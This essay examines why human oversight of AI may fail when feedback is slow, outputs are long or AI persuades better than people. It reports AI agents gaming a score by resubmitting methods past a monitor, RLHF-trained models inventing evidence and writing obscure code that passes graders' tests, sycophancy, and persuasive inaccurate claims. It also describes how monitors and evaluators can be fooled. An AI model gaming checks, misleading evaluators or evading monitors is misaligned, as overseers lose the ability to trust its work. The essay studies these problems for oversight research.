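In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7%. The reasons in its output were sensible, including the large number of viruses that cause colds and the short time left for clinical trials. But even in 2040 this forecast will be almost impossible to grade. If colds halve, the forecast might have been wrong, or this might have been the roughly one time in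 14 that a 7% event happens. The output also included a warning that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so people may not agree on whether they have halved.

Old forecasts have the same problem. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined predictions of ten years or more to measure their accuracy, but revealed little. Many were too vague to mark as right or wrong, and few came with probabilities. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be hard to find, sometimes because nobody was still measuring the quantity it predicted.

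The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' forecasts by asking precise questions and waiting for the outcomes. In his research, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible because small accidents can change the course of history.

A later study gives slightly more reason for hope. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders,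 so expertise does help with some long-range questions. However, the last of the 25-year forecasts couldn't be scored until 2022, and the study tested only human forecasters, not AI.

A few results do little to settle whether forecasters can predict AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress for several years running, which might mean that their methods don't work for AI. Some experts reply that AI abilities rise together, so all these misses may amount to one piece of bad luck.

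People are using such forecasts anyway. The AI forecasting company Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, organisations will probably ask many more long-range questions than human forecasters ever answered for them, and good scores on short-range questions may persuade them to trust the answers.

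### A trial that reported on last year's models

An evaluation can arrive late even when each result comes quickly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. A beginner can find out within days whether a batch of cells has survived, but the researchers needed eight weeks to run the trial and published the results six months later.

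Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the procedures. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome measured, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

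With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, and the trial corrected the impression those scores alone would have given. It doesn't show whether the correction still applies. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may do this less. At the seven-week pace, the leading model would have changed three or four times between the last session and the publication of the results. A government deciding in February 2026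 how much the newest models could help a beginner still had to extrapolate from older ones.

### Business and policy strategy

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists hard-to-verify work among the main weaknesses of AI. It finds that AI performance lags in strategic work, where the results of many decisions take a long time to appear and are difficult to trace to any particular action. Its description of AI is somewhat dated, since it has people ahead on most tasks that take more than a few hours, but these results are difficult to trace whichever model gives the advice.

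Suppose a retailer follows an AI system's advice to close its city-centre shops, and three years later its profits are up 10%. In the meantime, interest rates have fallen and its main competitor has gone bankrupt. Nobody can run those three years again with the shops open, so the retailer may never know whether the advice helped.

Strategy depends on forecasts of what each choice would lead to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes two kinds. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if some condition comes true, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. A causal forecast says how much the condition would change that chance. The two can be very different, because a weak economy might cause both the victory and the crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions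 than on ordinary ones, and the experts interviewed thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters.

The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see directly what the decision caused. They get results in hours that a real government would wait decades for, but doing well in a game doesn't show that an AI system understands an economy.

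Evaluators can still look for flaws in a strategy before anyone carries it out. In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons. This may expose mistakes that the team had been too polite to mention. But without results, nobody can tell whether the objections that sound most serious are the ones that matter.

### Alignment research with and without a measurable target

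Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies hope to automate much of it, which makes people's ability to grade it unusually important. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides the field by how people can check the work. He is optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which would include, for example, an argument about whether a model that passes every test today would still behave well once it was much more powerful. He proposes automating the experimental and formal research first, then using large amounts of that research to help automate the conceptual part safely.

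Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Alignment research has to end in an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe to use. Researchers can't test this directly without putting a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to decide what that evidence implies and how much the separate pieces overlap. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong, and AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

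In most sciences, later experiments gradually expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but eventually gave up the idea. With a powerful AI system, the evidence that a safety judgement was overconfident could be the very disaster it was supposed to prevent. Research into making AI more capable avoids this problem because developers can train a model, test it and try again.

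In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere reported strong results on the part of this work that can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception, flattery of users and made-up facts. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again.

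Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%, so an agent couldn't do well by raising the score on one benchmark and neglecting another.

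The agents made progress on all ten problems. On each, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the best AI method beat the best human idea every time. This comparison favoured the agents because people spent up to eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

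A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating by a system that was.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model it trained scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, while the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A score of 65% is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 was training the model to do well on this same kind of audit.

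These results refute the claim that alignment research is too slow to grade, but only for known problems with good tests. They don't cover conceptual research, and Chen and colleagues agree that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. Nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training, or whether they hold when people use the models for real work. A problem that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Somebody also had to judge that these benchmarks measure deception well enough to be worth improving on, which is the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

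Chen and colleagues expect feedback to slow down as the problems get harder. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so an agent that can now try hundreds of ideas might have time for only a few. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where results are easier to get.

One objection to Carlsmith's division is that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* reports finding very different published figures for how quickly the body reabsorbs certain brain chemicals, which someone has to make sense of. If so, companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at this kind of reasoning anyway. This is somewhat reassuring, although biologists who misinterpret a measurement can usually repeat it.

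### Slow feedback may hold AI back as well

The best argument against this idea is that AI systems also need feedback to learn, as Toner points out, so they may stay weak at work that takes years to grade. People would then keep their lead in strategy and long-range forecasting, and experienced evaluators could continue to catch AI mistakes. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

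This probably slows AI down, but it protects oversight less than it seems to. A system doesn't have to be better than people to get bad work past them, as the consultants' brand case showed. Skills can also carry over from work that is graded sooner. The leading forecasting systems run on general language models that nobody trained specifically for those questions, and a system that answers questions about next month will also answer one about 2040.

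The human lead may also be small. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 of them, the experts did better in 8, and the rest showed no clear difference. When clues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it uses them the same way every time. But someone building a formula needs many similar cases with known results, and a government deciding whether to join a war has very few. The argument that AI will lag is strongest for rare decisions like that.

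If experts were never better than newspaper readers at some long-range forecasts, they could not grade those forecasts even before AI. AI would make this lack of oversight matter more by producing far more of these forecasts, with better explanations, for people who have no way to tell which ones to believe.

Several kinds of evidence could show which side is closer to the truth:

- **Forecasts at several distances.** Researchers could put the same kinds of questions to people and AI systems for three months, one year and five years ahead. If AI's results fall behind people's as the distance grows, that would support the view that slow feedback holds AI back. If AI keeps level but experts can no longer tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, slow feedback is hurting the evaluators more.
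- **Old decisions with hidden results.** Experts could compare several strategies for a real but little-known case from the past, including some with serious planted errors. If they catch errors in plans that played out over months but not in plans that took years, that would favour the claim that oversight fails first where feedback is slow. If they do equally well on both, the claim is in trouble.
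- **AI systems with old knowledge.** *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it to predict what came next. Researchers could then grade forecasts over decades at once. The difficulty is making sure that nothing about those decades has leaked into the training data, and a model limited to old texts might be much weaker than current ones.

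## Persuasion and very long outputs: limits that all human evaluators share

Slow feedback is a serious problem in business strategy but hardly one in Go, while other limits affect human evaluators in every field. Lawyers and chemists read at about the same speed, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and sometimes believe a well-made argument for a false conclusion. These shared limits are the strongest argument for the one-wave view. An AI system that wrote more than people could read, or argued too persuasively for them to resist, could defeat evaluators in every field where they grade its work by reading it.

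### How long it would take to read everything

Brysbaert (2019), *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Practice can't raise reading speed very far. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at no more than 800 words a minute, in a laboratory where words appeared one at a time so readers didn't have to move their eyes.

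AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that a token is three-quarters of an English word, so:

reading time in hours = tokens × 0.75 / (words per minute × 60)

The table applies this to a million tokens and to the 130 billion that OpenAI says its agents produced while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, with a working year of 2,000 hours.

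| Reading speed | One million tokens | 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 240 words a minute (average) | 52 hours | 3,400 working years |
| 300 words a minute (fast) | 42 hours | 2,700 working years |
| 800 words a minute (laboratory limit) | 16 hours | 1,000 working years |

About 77,000 people would have had to read day and night at average speed to keep up with the agents during the 88 hours they took. The true figure is probably higher, because much of the text must have been mathematics and code, which people read far more slowly than prose.

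Hardly anyone needed to read it, though. Most of those tokens were intermediate work that the agents discarded, and nobody has to follow that work to know that a machine-checked theorem is true. Reading matters much more for judging how the agents behaved. They sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof. If ten of these had shown agents planning to break a rule, someone who read a random 10,000 messages would have had less than a 4% chance of seeing any of the ten. An AI monitor could read every message, but people would then be relying on its judgement of what to report.

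### What people lose by splitting the reading

Ten people could split a million tokens and each finish reading their share in a little over five hours. Splitting the text works well when each part can be judged alone, as with separate answers to a thousand patients.

Dividing a long output among several readers works badly when the mistake lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, and two of them contradict each other. If ten people read 100 claims each, the chance that the same person gets both is about 10%. The readers can compare notes afterwards, but each will have left out details that seemed harmless. A single reader would see both claims, perhaps days apart, and would have to remember the first when they reached the second.

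Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few unrelated items. Experts can hold more in their own field because they see familiar patterns where beginners see separate details. Chess masters can reconstruct a position from a real game after looking at it for a few seconds, but they lose most of their advantage over beginners when the pieces are placed at random. The limit therefore varies somewhat by subject, and experts would lose some of their advantage if an AI system worked in ways that didn't match the patterns they know.

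People with too much to take in also rely on shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. These shortcuts are not specific to any subject.

### AI systems against debate champions

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June and has since been revised. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

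In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

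The human persuaders had strong incentives and a lot of help. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
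| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and could have been due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI systems' average.

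The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters.

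AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This fading is important in politics but does little to protect evaluators, who usually approve an output within minutes or hours of reading it.

AI has improved quickly at persuasion. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters.

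### Could people tell which claims were true?

Changing someone's mind about a policy differs from getting a wrong answer past a grader, because the proposals had no right answer and the participants weren't looking for mistakes. A quiz is a closer comparison. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, summarises a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive in a quiz than people who earned money for succeeding.

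Hackenburg and colleagues also used an automatic system to extract the factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The participants apparently couldn't tell how accurate the claims were. The share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

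Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. So a system can apparently gain influence by making more claims, whether or not they are true.

AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, though all ten were political. The lead was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But knowing more than most people about an issue doesn't make someone a specialist, and none of the participants had time set aside to check what they read. The persuaders were also strangers typing in a chat window, and people may respond differently to colleagues or to someone in the same room.

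### What happens when developers train for approval

An AI system trained on people's ratings may learn to persuade evaluators even if no one intends it to. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. The reward model then scores the system's answers during training.

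Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers used a reward model to train the reading models. They had too few human ratings to train one for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, to approximate how the evaluators checked code.

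The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. In the first reading set-up, people's overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

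The trained models misled people differently on each task. On the stories, they invented evidence, quoted selectively and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' tests.

### A dispute about the training

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious problems in the experiment's code. The training software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could only score arguments on how good they sounded. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and may learn only to sound convincing.

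The critics repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They didn't test the other reading set-up or repeat the human part of the study. They still think training for approval can teach systems to mislead people.

The LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting texts short is common in training software, and that they withheld the stories to imitate human raters who have no time to check long sources. The second point is partly persuasive, because real raters often lack that time. But the original paper presented its training as ordinary practice and didn't mention these choices, so its figures are poor evidence about how often normal training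 produces misleading systems.

The human results are easier to defend because they don't depend on how the arguments came about. People who could look at the story or run the program accepted many more wrong answers from one version of the model than from the other, and the same kind of pressure misled both readers and programmers.

A panel of evaluators would also have been misled. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the effect wasn't confined to a few gullible people. Suppose nine people judge each wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each person accepts a wrong answer 41% of the time, the panel accepts it 29% of the time, but if each accepts it 65% of the time, the panel accepts it 83% of the time. Adding evaluators helps when most of them are right, but makes the panel less accurate when a shared weakness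 leaves most of them wrong.

### How training magnifies a small preference

A bias can matter even when it is too small to notice in a single evaluator. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy (2026)* gives a theoretical account of one such bias, the preference for answers that agree with the user's beliefs. If raters reward agreement, the reward model learns to score it higher, and training against that model strengthens the AI's tendency to agree.

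The usual formula for this type of training shows how strong the effect can be:

odds after training = odds before × e^(d/β)

Training with a reward model multiplies the odds that a system gives the agreeable answer by e^(d/β), where d is how much higher the reward model scores that answer and β is how strongly the training holds the system to its original behaviour. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable but wrong answer 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, d is then the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a system that agreed half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Developers use the same reward model for many subjects, so one slight bias could appear in all of them.

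Experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) support this. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On political questions, it also made vague, evasive wording about 9.8% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6.1% more frequent. True but misleading statements became about 4% more frequent.

### Plausible errors across subjects

Large language models used to fail in ways that people could see. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined how this changed in a 2024 *Nature* paper, comparing several families of models on several kinds of task and asking people to judge the answers. *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable* reports that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger models with more training on feedback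 much more often gave sensible-looking wrong answers. On difficult questions, the human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors.

The researchers found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no mistakes or people could spot the mistakes, so people can't depend on the models even for easy questions. Schellaert concluded that user supervision won't solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much.

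The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date, and today's systems would get many of those questions right. People would therefore face fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be no easier to notice. They may even be harder to notice, since someone who has read fifty correct answers has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

Professionals also rely too much on AI advice. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer on the brand case could solve it without help. *Plausibility as Failure (2025)* suggests one reason. People judge a model's output partly by its fluency and citations, which can hide factual errors. Checking the facts takes effort, and polished text makes that effort seem unnecessary. Invented precedents can mislead lawyers in this way, as can invented clinical trials with doctors.

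### Which remedies depend on the subject

People can ask other AI systems to check long outputs. These systems read quickly enough, but they share some human weaknesses. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and AI models both looked for flaws in written chains of reasoning, and both had the most difficulty with omissions. The models caught 70 to 94% of contradictions but only 30 to 68% of missing steps. A contradiction appears in the text, but readers have to work out for themselves that a step is missing.

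Instructing AI reviewers to verify content helps to some extent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review? (2026)* tested two openly available models on material with 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when instructed to verify the content. Neither model is close to today's best, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI reviewer checks everything it reads.

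Human evaluators can also learn to be suspicious. When the programming evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted a wrong program, they usually reported 75% confidence instead of 100%, probably because they knew how easy it is to miss bugs. More people were completely sure of wrong answers on the reading task. Evaluators who know the common mistakes in their field have some protection against persuasive text, though perhaps not against new kinds of mistakes.

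A simpler remedy is to demand shorter answers. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed, and most medical advice or legal correspondence fits on a page or two. An organisation could insist on one claim at a time, each with a source, and give evaluators as much time as they need. But the restricted AI systems were still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and a long piece of software can't be shortened to a page without leaving things out.

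The most effective remedy is to train models on whether their answers are correct instead of on people's impressions of them, and subjects differ most in whether they allow this. Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Developers can use this method only where a computer can recognise a right answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

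### One ceiling, reached at different times

Even though all human evaluators share some limits, oversight can fail at different times in different fields, because AI outputs in some fields are already closer to those limits. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator can spend one 40-hour week on each output, enough to read 576,000 words once. A typical output is 9,000 words long in one field and 144,000 in another, and both lengths double every six months. The longer outputs pass the evaluator's limit after one year and the shorter ones after three. If lengths doubled every two months instead, the gap between the two failures would shrink from two years to eight months.

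Persuasion is more likely to make oversight fail in several domains at about the same time. A model that argues better about immigration will probably also argue better about drug trials and company mergers. Every organisation that uses it gets the improvement on the day it is released, but the people evaluating its arguments don't get any better at judging them. One release could therefore weaken evaluators' judgement at once in all the fields where they have little to go on except the text, such as strategy, policy advice and the conceptual side of alignment research.

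Oversight would then fail in many fields at about the same time, but mostly not in fields with an independent check, such as a final score, a machine-checked proof or a laboratory result that arrives soon enough. In the two-by-two table of AI progress and evaluators' limits, shared limits made simultaneous failure more likely. That applies only where people have to judge by reading. In other fields, the tools available to evaluators make oversight fail at different times.

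The evidence for even this partial wave is incomplete. Hackenburg and colleagues tested opinions about policy, and Wen and colleagues tested people in a hurry. A more direct test would give specialists from several fields the same amount of time to grade persuasive wrong answers in their own subject, and repeat this with each new model. If their error rates rose together, the shared limits would be the main cause. If doctors' error rates rose years before engineers', differences between the fields would matter more.

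## Task length and verifiability compared with subject area

Whether people have to judge AI work just by reading it depends on the task as well as the subject. Mathematicians can be sure that a machine-checked theorem is true, but they may wait years to learn whether a new definition is useful. It may be a mistake to ask when oversight will fail "in mathematics" or "in medicine", because in any subject people may still be able to grade short, checkable tasks well after they can no longer grade long, open-ended ones.

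| Subject | Easier to grade | Harder to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prove a theorem whose Lean statement experts have agreed on | Propose a definition that will lead to good mathematics over the next decade |
| Software | Find a security hole in a program | Show that a new million-line program has no security holes |
| Medicine | Say whether a scan shows a tumour, with a biopsy due in a few days | Plan twenty years of care for a patient with several chronic diseases |

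Finding a security hole in a program and showing that the program has none require the same expertise. Anyone can check a reported hole by running the attack, but showing that there are no holes means ruling out everything an attacker might try.

The harder tasks in the table tend to be longer and harder to check, but length and difficulty of checking don't always go together. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, but a computer can confirm the theorem. A forecast about 2040 can be one sentence long, but nobody can grade it for 14 years.

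Length matters most when people check work by reading it. Suppose each hour of work has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. The chance that no serious mistake gets past review is then 98% for a one-hour task, 72% for a 16-hour task (0.98¹⁶), and about 4% for a task that takes four working weeks. A machine check that covers every step removes this effect of length.

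### How METR measures task length

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, regardless of how long the AI system runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

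success rate = S(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. S is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the four-scale model of people and AI, and equals 50% when t equals h. β averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

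The horizon is much shorter when we require a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%.

Task length also leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined success, its results on these tasks would have been much more alike.

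METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and can be scored by a computer. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks leave little room for value judgements, a limitation Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged. The tasks vary greatly in length but are nearly all easy to check, so they can't show how much length or ease of checking matters to a human grader.

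### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same curve to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

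Closing a fifty-fold gap between horizons takes fewer than six doublings, or just under two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Models could therefore have a much shorter horizon in one kind of work than in another and still reach a given horizon in both only a couple of years apart.

AI performance varied as much within computer work as it did between subjects. Epoch AI cites a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

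METR also found that task length predicts difficulty well in some kinds of work and poorly in others. Models did much worse on longer programming puzzles but only slightly worse on questions about longer videos. METR suspects that a longer video adds few steps to the task, since a question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few scenes. On graduate-level science questions, length seemed to have a large effect on the older GPT-4 Turbo's performance but little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

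This probably applies to graders too, who have the most trouble with long outputs whose parts depend on one another. METR makes a similar distinction about tasks. It treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

The 2025 figures are rough. METR had to estimate many of the human times, and one of its researchers got the times for one mathematics test by solving a sample of the questions himself. The benchmarks also cover almost no management or nursing work, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

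*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

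Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR chose these tasks because they matter for automating AI research, so they belong to the same broad subject as many of the week-long technical tasks that models can now finish.

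OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also show wide differences within one subject. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. They succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, at launching them 35% of the time, and at writing the code that runs finished models for users 25% of the time. Success rates differed by up to 54 percentage points between types of task, and by 11 points between the two lengths. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two lengths are close together and the types of task may also differ in length.

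### Measurements that fail as tasks get longer

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and long tasks are expensive to build and time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the version used for most of 2026 take people 16 hours or longer. When METR (2026) announced that version, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

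Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended.

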